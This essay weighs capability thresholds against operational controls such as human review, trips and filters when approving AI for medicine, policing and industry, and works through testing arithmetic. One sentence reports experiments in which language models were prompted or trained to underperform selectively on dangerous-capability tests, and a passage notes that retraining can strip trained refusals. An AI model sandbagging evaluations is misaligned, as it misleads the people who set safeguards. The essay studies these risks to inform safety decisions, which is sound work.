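# Capability thresholds and operational controls in deciding where an AI system may be used

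## The question and the terms it depends on

Hospitals, police forces, armies and regulators increasingly have to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do work in which a mistake can kill, injure or wrongly punish someone. Some set a level of performance that the system must reach before anyone uses it. Others focus mostly on controls around the system, such as human review, restricted access or a means of shutting it down. Many approvals combine the two, and people disagree about which should matter more.

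Suppose a company offers a hospital a diagnostic model that is right 92% of the time. The hospital has to decide whether to use it, what to use it for, and what evidence to ask for first. It can't settle any of these questions from the accuracy figure alone. Imagine 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, and a model that is right about 92% of the sick and 92% of the healthy. It finds 46 of the 50 sick patients but also raises a false alarm for 76 healthy people, so about six in ten of its alarms are wrong. A program that answered "healthy" every time would be right 95% of the time but would find none of the sick patients. *A comprehensive study on cervical cancer diagnosis using deep learning* describes this problem in cervical screening data, where fewer than 5% of samples show the lesions that matter. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, in *ESR Essentials*, advises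 hospitals to test a tool on their own patients and images even when it has the CE mark required for sale in Europe.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on what to adopt, is a real case that involves all three decisions. NICE looked at five products that mark possible fractures for staff in urgent care. It allowed four and limited the fifth, qMSK, to research; its reviewers had found no study that compared clinicians' readings with and without qMSK. The four may only assist a clinician, two of them for patients of any age and two for patients aged two and over. Their makers have two years to collect further evidence on a list of open questions, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if they do not.

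The scores behind this decision were modest. In one of the main studies, emergency physicians found 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with BoneView, one of the four products. NICE nevertheless rated the clinical risk as low, partly because the tools seem to improve accuracy, but mainly because a clinician still decides on treatment and a trained reporter reviews the X-ray afterwards.

The *permitted scope* of a system is the tasks, users, places and degree of autonomy for which someone has approved it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital specify the patients, the setting, the decision at issue, its timing, the alternative for comparison, and the actions that may follow. The *evidence requirement* is the amount and kind of testing that the approver demands before granting a given scope. The approver can also require evidence after approval, as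 in NICE's two-year condition. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends both for hospital imaging in general, with validation on local data before installation and monitoring for as long as the tool runs.

The performance required of a tool depends on the scope of its use. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that would clear normal chest X-rays with no human reader. In the studies they cite, developers tuned such software to catch more than 99% of abnormal films. This lowered specificity to between 28% and 67%, so between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal films still went to a radiologist. These figures are not directly comparable with the 74% for fractures, which describes physicians using software and a different part of the body, but they do show how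 much more developers require of a tool when nobody reads the film after it. In the United Kingdom, even 99% would not be enough at present, because the radiation regulations require a human to sign off every report.

### Two thresholds that point in opposite directions

A *suitability threshold* is the minimum measured performance or reliability that a system must show before anyone may use it for a given task. For example, a hospital sets one when it requires 99% sensitivity before letting software report on its own.

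A *dangerous-capability threshold* is a level of ability to cause harm above which a developer may not release a system without stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's version, which requires any system that reaches the company's "High" level to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risk of severe harm.

The same improvement in a model can therefore be desirable under one threshold and a concern under the other. As a model that finds security flaws in software scores higher, it gets closer to the floor, below which a company should not rely on it to repair its own code. It also gets closer to the ceiling, where an attacker could use it to break into other people's software and the developer has to add protection before offering it to the public.

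The two thresholds also require different kinds of testing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do under ideal conditions with every help, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do in real use. A tester checking a ceiling needs to measure capabilities, the most the model could do for a determined and well-equipped person. A tester checking a floor needs something closer to propensities, such as how the model performs on an ordinary working day with blurred images and hurried staff. It is therefore dangerous to overestimate the model when checking a floor or to underestimate it when checking a ceiling. Underestimation is a practical concern because *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam et al., 2026) cites experiments in which researchers prompted or trained language models to underperform selectively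 on tests of dangerous abilities.

People use "capability threshold" for both a ceiling and a minimum score. In discussions of the most advanced general-purpose models it nearly always means the ceiling, but someone writing about medical devices could easily mean the minimum. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, defines capability thresholds as abilities at which models may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". The Forum treats them as a stand-in for risk, which developers cannot yet estimate reliably, and accepts that they may not account for how people will actually use a system.

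Other vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common "floor" for AI companies, meaning a minimum trigger for safeguards that all companies would share, but this is a rule about ceilings. Engineers also use "threshold" for the score at which a model's output changes from "normal" to "abnormal", or from "no match" to "match".

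Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, uses "threshold" in another sense, to mean how often an intervention must help rather than the minimum score a diagnostic model must reach. He studied a correction to software that searches medical records, which improved the search in some configurations and worsened it in others. If the average benefit is *b*, the average harm is *h*, and costs are negligible, applying the correction everywhere gives a net benefit once the share of cases that benefit exceeds *h* / (*b* + *h*). In his data the two averages were almost equal, at about 0.076 and 0.077 on a measure of search quality, so the break-even share was about one half. None of the 55 published systems he examined had been tested with the correction, so the actual share was not available in the literature. A hospital would have to measure the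 effect on its own records.

### Model, system and deployment

Before applying either threshold, an approver has to know what it applies to. A *model* is the trained network, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. A *system* is the model together with the instructions, databases, tools and other software that make it usable. A *deployment* is a system used in a particular place, by particular people, for a particular purpose.

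Stix and colleagues illustrate the last step with two military uses of AI. A system that transcribes archived documents for an army carries little risk, while one that the same army actively uses for targeting carries a great deal. They also distinguish what a system can reach, such as an email account or the internet, from what it has permission to do there. Two deployments of the same model can differ in both.

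Konrad and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to a specific deployment, never to a model in general. They argue that the same model may be acceptable for drafting low-stakes text but not for autonomous diagnosis. Part of their evidence is a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. On one complex problem, however, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked without it. This is one experiment on office work and provides no direct evidence about hospitals or weapons, but it is still a good reason to distrust a single score for a model that does many jobs.

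Capability ceilings often have to apply before a model is deployed. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise every later deployment, so it has to judge the harm the model could do no matter who uses it.

### What operational controls act on

An *operational control* is a measure around the model that limits harm in use. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" more narrowly, for measures that work before or during operation, and put most review after the event under "oversight". They classify both by timing and by how much a human takes part. Someone deciding whether to approve a use gains more from asking what each measure acts on, because that shows where an error could still get through.

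Some controls act on the input and the setting, such as NICE's age limits. *From model failure to system harm* recommends another for healthcare, which is that the system should recognise cases outside the conditions it was validated for and then abstain or pass them to a person. Other controls act on the output, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a second program that checks a result before anyone sees it.

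Controls on the user include training, identity checks, restricted access and small procedural steps. For example, NICE suggests that clinicians read the X-ray before they look at the software's result, so that they do not come to rely on it. Fatigue and routine can weaken such measures without anybody deciding to drop them.

Controls on the action limit what can follow from a system's output without changing the output itself. Manheim and Homewood mention infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges and industrial robots inside safety cages. A pump with a maximum dose will not exceed it, even if the software requests more with high confidence, but it will still deliver a wrong dose within the permitted range.

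Recovery means correcting an error after earlier controls have failed to stop it. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, and a hospital can recall a patient when a later report shows a missed fracture. Recovery works only if somebody notices the error and the harm can be reversed, so it is a poor main defence where people can die within minutes.

### Where the model ends and the control begins

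When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user cannot tell whether the model was trained to decline such requests or a separate filter caught a request the model might have answered. A rough test is whether the safeguard is still there after the model's weights are copied to another machine. A trained refusal is part of the weights and is copied with them, so it is a property of the model. The filter is not copied, so it is an operational control.

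Manheim and Homewood, by contrast, count trained refusals as controls, along with the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation, because both are in place before the model answers and prevent it from doing something it otherwise could. On their account, a user who retrains the model until it stops refusing has defeated a control. This usage is reasonable, but a developer might count the same refusals in a test twice, first as proof that the model's dangerous abilities are low and then as a safeguard against those abilities.

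The border also depends on how broadly one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can treat the inspector as an outside check on the line, or they can treat the line and inspector as one system and ask how many faulty goods leave the building. The 74% in the fracture study measures physicians and software together, so a suitability threshold for the software alone would need a different number.

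### Residual risk and high stakes

*Residual risk* is the risk left after all controls are in place. It is almost never zero, so someone has to accept it on behalf of the people who will bear it. In the fracture case, it includes fractures that both the software and the clinician miss, and possibly lower accuracy for patients from ethnic minorities, which NICE describes as an open concern.

How much residual risk is tolerable depends on the domain. Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and complexity or lack of time makes it likely to spread before anyone can respond. They were writing about loss of control over advanced AI, but both criteria apply equally well to a chemical plant or a car on a motorway. Irreversible harm should also count as severe, even when it unfolds slowly, as with years in prison after a false identification.

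Their list omits whether the people at risk chose to take that risk. A patient can often refuse a procedure, but a pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with an automated car, and a suspect has no say in how the police search a database of faces. A *high-stakes domain* is one where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, there is little time to correct them, and many of those exposed did not choose the risk. Few domains have all of these features to the same degree. Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment for a handful of uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

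### The two positions

One side holds that nobody should use a system for a task until it meets a technical standard for that task. In this view, supervision and procedures may add protection, but they cannot make up for a system's failure to meet the standard.

The other side holds that suitability depends on the use, so the same system may be acceptable in one deployment but not in another. The controls around the system help determine both its permitted scope and the evidence an approver should demand.

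## The two arguments and the arithmetic behind them

### The case for putting the threshold first

People who favor setting a capability threshold first point out that a control can block a harmful output but cannot supply the correct one that the model failed to produce. If a filter blocks a wrong diagnosis, the patient avoids the wrong treatment but still has an undiagnosed illness.

That may be acceptable where stopping is safe, but in some settings doing nothing is dangerous too. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the example of an automated train's doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. A lock that always kept them shut between stations would trap passengers in a fire. The software has to distinguish an emergency from normal operation, and adding a lock does not give it that ability.

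Human review cannot catch the cases a model misses if the reviewer sees only the cases it flags. The diagnostic model in the earlier example flagged 122 of 1,000 patients but missed four of the sick. Suppose a specialist who never makes a mistake examines everyone it flagged. She clears all the false alarms but never sees the four missed patients, so the hospital still finds only 92% of the sick. It could ask her to check one in ten of the other 878 people as well, but those 88 extra examinations would find, on average, less than half of one missed patient.

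Sometimes nobody has time to step in. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, they warn that a failure can spread through a group of interacting agents faster than a human can intervene. They recommend moving oversight towards automatic guardrails, which then have to be good enough to work without a person.

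The argument about nominal controls is more political. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people should ask whether a product works before they discuss its ethics, because a product that doesn't work has little benefit to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market. The paper draws on 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, selected from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies because a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks. Others had engineering faults, broke down in conditions their makers had not planned for, or could not do what the sellers claimed.

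One of their cases is a formula that Idaho used to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had thrown out two thirds of the historical records because of errors, and some recipients saw sudden, drastic cuts. The state had people to review appeals, so in principle a human could correct a mistake. But according to an account Raji and colleagues quote, these reviewers would say they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

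In another case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that foreign students had taken in the United Kingdom. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas before it had obtained an expert opinion on these results, which it could not validate itself. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the accusation. Here too, people could appeal, but only after they had been harmed, and they had to do the work of contesting the decision.

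These cases come from a list of publicised failures, so they cannot show how often AI systems fail. Some of the government systems did not use machine learning. Not all of the cases support a threshold. Raji and colleagues include missing safety features among their causes of failure, and their example is a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could switch off, sometimes by accident, by waving at it. No engineer can make gesture recognition perfect, and the safety feature they found missing was a failsafe, which is a control.

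In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined whether people can do the checking that governments expect of them. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. After comparing them with research on how people use algorithms, he concluded that the great majority of the evidence is against the policies.

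The research he cites shows that people defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. Training reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more when it is wrong. People do override algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. One difficulty is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

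Green's second objection is that oversight can make a poor tool look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within the next two years, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be accurate and appropriate for sentencing if it does. The court relied on the judge's discretion and so avoided deciding whether COMPAS was accurate or appropriate. Green's rule is that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they would trust it only with frequent human overrides.

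Green leaves open the possibility that oversight can work. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. NICE suggests the same order for reading X-rays. Green calls the possible gains from better design an open empirical question, but he would require the agency to prove that its oversight works before it adopts the tool. An approver seems to have little reason to accept less, since the agency would have to test the algorithm anyway.

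### The case for starting from the use

The opposing argument is that "unsuitable" has no definite meaning until someone names the use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, people have to specify a context before they can ask a meaningful safety question. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a developer could make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the defences in email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

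This is a good argument against expecting a model to prevent its own misuse, but it is weaker when the concern is error. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their reasoning applies "less strongly" to accidents and some other failures, and that studying the model itself makes sense where people may rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that developers have to work out where each one belongs.

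Leveson, a pioneer of the engineering discipline called system safety, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably is still unsafe if it releases poison into the neighbourhood. A worker who breaks the written procedure to avert an accident is unreliable by her definition, but acts safely.

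One of her examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who normally closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had returned to the wheelhouse before departure, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them. Leveson also traces the accident to decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo and the timetable, made by people who did not know how their choices affected one another. An indicator light would have shown the captain that the doors were open, without making any part of the ship stronger or more reliable.

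*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same lesson to AI and recommends looking for hazards in the whole system before working on the reliability of its parts. A hazard here is a state that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. Designers can try to make such a state impossible, which may be cheaper and more certain than improving the model.

Evidence about a system is also specific to a use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the airliner. The airliner's version differed in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

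A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could have passed a demanding test of how well it predicted costs and still have sent help to the wrong people. Kroll and colleagues still regard good performance as necessary for responsible design, but they deny that it establishes safety.

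Reid and colleagues make this approach more practical. They distinguish between controls that prevent failures, controls that limit the damage once a failure has begun, and assurance activities that check whether the other controls work. An organisation may accept more failures and use fewer controls when the possible harm is minor. If the possible harm is severe, it needs more and stronger controls, and may still decide against deployment if it concludes that they are not enough.

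Much of this is compatible with the case for thresholds. Raji and colleagues tried to define functionality as fitness for an intended use, but found this incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Green requires stronger validation as the stakes rise. Both already consider particular uses. The remaining disagreement is whether, for a given use, strong controls can justify approving a model that would be too weak without them.

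### Uses that some people would exclude altogether

A third position is that some uses should be off limits however well the model performs and whatever controls surround it. Stix and colleagues, for example, reject giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, they argue that even if developers succeeded in making advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, ordinary malfunctions might still occur, because they are hard to rule out in advance. When one failure could kill millions of people, a very small residual risk may still be too large.

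Leveson describes the trade-off from an engineer's perspective. The surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally is not to build it. The most effective alternatives also make the bomb less likely to detonate when intended, so a government that insists on having it must accept some risk of either an accidental detonation or a failure to detonate.

Green would exclude uses for a different reason. He argues for "red lines" around uses that violate basic notions of justice and human rights, such as predictive policing. Critics of such tools believe the injustice would persist, or grow, if the predictions became more accurate. Better human oversight would not help either, since it would make the tool look more legitimate and harder to oppose. People who accept this argument need not wait for test results, because no result would change their answer.

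Other exclusions do depend on whether the system can work. In discussing software meant to infer criminality from a face, Raji and colleagues find no plausible connection between a person's appearance and a tendency to commit crimes, apart from bias in who gets labelled a criminal. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on how the United States could regulate "impossible AI", recommends concentrating on whether systems work and produce valid results, partly because general rules of that kind would also cover the impossible products. An exclusion on this ground is a suitability threshold that no system can meet. A ban would still save regulators from testing every new product marketed with the same claim.

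### How a control changes the amount of testing

For everything short of an outright exclusion, the dispute over strong controls and weak models is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a control has a chance to stop each harmful error a model makes, then

**harm rate = model error rate × miss rate**

The *miss rate* is the share of the model's harmful errors that the control fails to stop. If a model makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and the control misses 1 in 100 of those errors, the model does harm in 1 of every 100,000 decisions.

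The miss rate has to be measured on cases where the model was wrong. A radiologist who is right about 99% of all X-rays may do much worse on the ones the model misread. The miss rate also has to match the type of error. A specialist who sees only flagged patients may stop nearly every false alarm, but she misses 100% of the disease the model fails to flag, so for that error the formula gives the same harm rate as the model alone.

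An approver then has to know how much testing supports a given error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives about 3/*p* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So *n* trials without an error support an error rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a result called the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than that, *n* trials would produce no errors less than about one time in twenty. Besides being independent, the trials have to be representative of real use, and the tester has to recognise every error.

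Suppose an approver will accept no more than 1 harmful decision in 100,000. Without a control, the model itself has to meet that rate, and showing that it does takes about 300,000 trials with no harmful decisions. With a control, the permitted model error rate is the target divided by the control's miss rate, and the number of trials needed falls in proportion to the miss rate.

| Control around the model | Miss rate | Highest acceptable model error rate | Clean trials of the model |
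|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| Reviewer who misses 40% of errors | 40% | 1 in 40,000 | about 120,000 |
| Control that misses 1% of errors | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Control that always misses a tenth of errors and 1% of the rest | 10.9% | about 1 in 10,900 | about 32,700 |

The miss rates are invented for the example. A reviewer who stops 60% of the errors prevents most of the harm, but the model still needs 120,000 clean trials because its error rate can be only two and a half times as high as it could be without her. With a control that stops 99% of errors, the model's error rate can be a hundred times as high.

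The last row contains a *common-cause failure*, in which the model and its control fail together for the same reason. A blurred X-ray may hide a fracture from both the software and the radiologist, and a checking program trained on the same mislabelled images as the model may repeat its mistakes. In this example, the control misses the tenth of the model's errors that share a cause and 1% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, nearly eleven times that of the control with no shared weakness. Improving the control on the other errors hardly helps, because even if it caught all of them, the miss rate would be 10% and the model would need 30,000 clean trials.

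Reid and colleagues describe how this can happen with AI agents. An organisation may run many copies of an agent from a single specification, so that one flaw appears in all of them and they fail together, unlike people who think independently. A company that has one copy check another may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

Kroll and colleagues object to a common use of this kind of calculation, in which someone multiplies the components' low failure probabilities, perhaps supplied by the manufacturer, and then ignores the risk because the result is tiny. Those probabilities may assume maintenance that nobody does. The objection also applies to the formula here, which covers only harm that begins with a model error. At Zeebrugge, people made locally reasonable decisions that together sank a ship, so there was no single error rate to multiply.

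### What the worked example leaves out

The drop from 300,000 trials to 3,000 assumes someone already knows the control's miss rate. To support a miss rate below 1%, a tester would need to see the control stop about 300 model errors without missing any. A model that errs once in 1,000 decisions takes about 300,000 decisions to produce 300 errors, which is as many trials as it would take to test the model without the control. The total is about the same for any other miss rate tested this way, because a better control requires more model errors to test, but the worse model it permits produces those errors proportionately faster.

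The saving is therefore real only if the tester can obtain errors with less effort. This is easy for a simple device such as an infusion pump, because a technician can send it hundreds of excessive dose requests in an afternoon and check that its limit holds every time. It is much harder with a human reviewer. A hospital can plant wrong results among the real ones, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes naturally, and staff who know about the test may pay more attention than usual. This is a strong practical reason to prefer a separate physical limit over a person watching a screen, where the task allows it.

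If one test supports the limit on the model's error rate at 95% confidence and another supports the limit on the control's miss rate at 95%, together they guarantee only 90% confidence that both limits hold, because each test has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. One remedy is to test each at 97.5%, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 3.7. In the example, this requires about 3,700 clean trials of the model and about 370 errors, all stopped by the control.

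The rule also assumes that no errors occur, which a developer cannot count on. After one error, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the model with no control would need about 470,000 trials instead of 300,000. A model has to be far better than the standard to have a good chance of passing the test without an error. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without one. With a tenth of that error rate, the chance is about 74%.

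Real conditions may also differ from test conditions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some faults in general-purpose AI might appear only in realistic use, or take a different form there, so even informative tests of a model may not be enough. For example, a million trials on clear images from one hospital cannot establish how well the software will work with an older scanner at another hospital.

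Even a good match can get worse after approval. Patients change, developers update the software, and reviewers who have seen no errors for months may pay less attention. If the control's miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, the harm rate in the example would increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 with no change to the model. A clinic that made 10,000 such decisions a year would then expect one harmful error every two years. If the clinic only counted injuries, it would probably take a long time to notice the change, so it would have to monitor the model's errors and the control's misses directly.

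### The limits of proof by testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined systems whose required failure rate is much lower still. Their main example is aviation, where the most critical systems may have a target of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run the unchanged software for three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this target.

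They also show that if a tester starts with no useful prior knowledge and watches a program run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has about a 99% chance of running for another 10 without failing, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. A clean record is therefore good evidence about a much shorter period but poor evidence about a much longer one. Companies that count failure-free driving miles face the same difficulty.

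Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence: how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, calculations based on a system's structure, and the quality of the engineering. Combining these with test results can justify more confidence than testing alone, but in their view still not enough. The paper is more than thirty years old, but its argument about test time is mathematical and still applies with faster computers. Faster computers can reduce the time testing takes by running simulations, provided that the simulations resemble the real world closely enough.

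No feasible test can confirm that a system meets a technical standard of one failure in a billion hours. Using several layers of control to reach the same figure doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires showing that the layers do not fail together, and evidence for that would be just as scarce. For the most dangerous uses, the realistic choices are to make safety depend on something simple enough to analyse thoroughly, to accept a risk that nobody has measured, or to refuse the use. This strengthens the case for excluding nuclear weapons from direct AI control.

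### Whether a control can make up for a missed standard

The threshold side's central claim holds for performance when the use is fixed, with the same task, patients, setting and degree of autonomy. Suppose a hospital wants software to clear chest X-rays with no human reader and requires it to catch 99% of abnormal films, but the software catches 92%. Restricting access, keeping detailed logs and installing a means of shutting the software down would not raise that rate. A radiologist who read every film could find some of the abnormal films it missed, but then the software would no longer be working alone.

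It is too strong when the standard concerns harm. If a separate automatic device stops 99% of a machine's dangerous movements, and has been tested on enough of them, the machine can meet the same harm target with a controller that errs a hundred times as often. The work may stop more often, which the owner may find annoying or expensive, but nobody is in greater danger. The device can compensate only for errors it can recognise, and only where stopping is safe.

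The claim fails more clearly when a control changes the use. Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, 70 of them in 200 cases that it can identify in advance as difficult. If the hospital sends those 200 to a doctor, the model makes 10 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 8% to 1.25%. The rate falls because the same model now handles easier cases, and the hospital needs a doctor for the rest.

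Reid and colleagues found businesses making this kind of trade. They consulted firms in insurance, financial services and other industries, and some of those offering AI agents to customers gave the agents narrow work under strict limits. For example, an agent might answer questions from a handbook and decline when it finds no relevant source. Such an agent can solve fewer problems, but it may be suitable for this work even when the same model would be unsuitable as an unrestricted adviser.

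A threshold still applies to the narrower job. An error rate of 1.25% may be acceptable for sorting appointment requests but far too high for ruling out cancer. The approver also has to make sure that the model is used only for the narrower job. If a doctor accepts whatever an assistive model suggests, the model is in effect making the diagnosis, which is the autonomous role for which it missed the standard. Green would have agencies test for this before deployment, with experiments on lay people and then on the professionals who will use the tool, and keep monitoring once it is in service.

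## Industrial and nuclear safety: matching the type of AI to its role

Factories have long relied on controllers that sometimes fail, so they commonly add a separate device that stops the machine. *Functional safety* is the engineering of such protection. A *safety function* brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when there is a risk of a particular dangerous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives emergency stops and protective stops as examples. A worker presses a button for an emergency stop, while a sensor can trigger a protective stop when somebody steps too close to a robot.

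The more risk a safety function has to remove, the more rarely it may fail. Suppose a furnace without protection would overheat dangerously once in ten years, and its owner will accept this at most once in 10,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the owner accepted one overheating in 1,000 years, the limit would be one failure in 100. This is the harm-rate formula with overheatings in place of model errors.

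### Why procedures come last

The general standard in this field, IEC 61508, ranks ways to reduce risk. Engineers should first make the design safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For the furnace, they might choose a burner too small to overheat it, then fit a device that cuts off the fuel, and finally train the staff and put up warnings.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, applies this approach to AI. Engineers call it TR 5469, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted its text unchanged. The report covers AI only in protective devices and their development, and offers no method for using AI to make a design safe or to inform users.

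The ranking puts a fuel cut-off well ahead of a warning sign, although both are operational controls. It implies that a company should not use a written procedure to make up for a dangerous controller if it could have fitted a protective device. This is narrower than the threshold side's claim that no procedure can make up for a missed standard. IEC 61508 defines functional safety to include "other risk reduction measures", and TR 5469 takes these to cover non-technical measures too, as long as engineers design them properly and consider human factors.

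### Technology classes and usage levels

The mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 therefore sorts AI in a table by how well engineers can assure it and what they use it for.

Engineers can develop and review *class I* technology with existing standards. For *class II*, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests to cover the rest. For *class III*, they know of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components of different classes. A neural network's underlying software libraries may be class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be class II or III. The developer of a neural network therefore has some reason to argue that it is class II rather than class III.

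The six usage levels describe how close the AI is to the safety function. Existing standards apply to class I at every level, so the table below shows only the other two classes.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
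| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, for example because it only runs diagnostics | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a safety-related system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a safety-related system, whose resulting function cannot decide automatically | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
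| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards |

"No adequate methods known" describes the state of knowledge when TR 5469 came out in January 2024. It isn't a ban, because technical reports aren't binding. But a company that wants to use class III technology inside a safety function has no recognised way to show that it is safe enough.

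Level D is open to all three classes because safety at this level doesn't depend on the AI. Engineers have to keep the AI separate from the safety function and limit its behaviour so that it can't interfere. TR 5469 allows an AI to keep learning in service only at Level D. At every other level, training has to finish before use, because further learning would change the behaviour that engineers tested.

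### A furnace run by a neural network

Suppose a steelworks wants a neural network to run the furnace described above. In one arrangement, classed as level A1, the network sets the fuel flow and only the network can cut the fuel off. The owner would have to show that, under this network, the furnace will overheat to a dangerous level less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 years of operation without a dangerous overheating, or 1,000 furnaces running for 30 years with an unchanged network.

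Simulation could provide some of this experience, but rare events would remain a problem. TR 5469 warns that training can fit a model to common conditions at the expense of rare ones, and overheating should be rare. It suggests including serious events in the data more often than they occur. The network then trains on more examples of them, but only of the kinds of overheating that somebody thought to include.

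In the other arrangement, the network only sets the fuel flow. A conventional trip, which is an automatic shutdown device, has its own temperature sensor and its own valve and cuts off the fuel at a fixed limit. The owner now has to prove several things about the trip:

- It detects every dangerous condition the network could cause. A temperature trip would not notice unburnt gas collecting in the chamber, so that hazard would need a device of its own.
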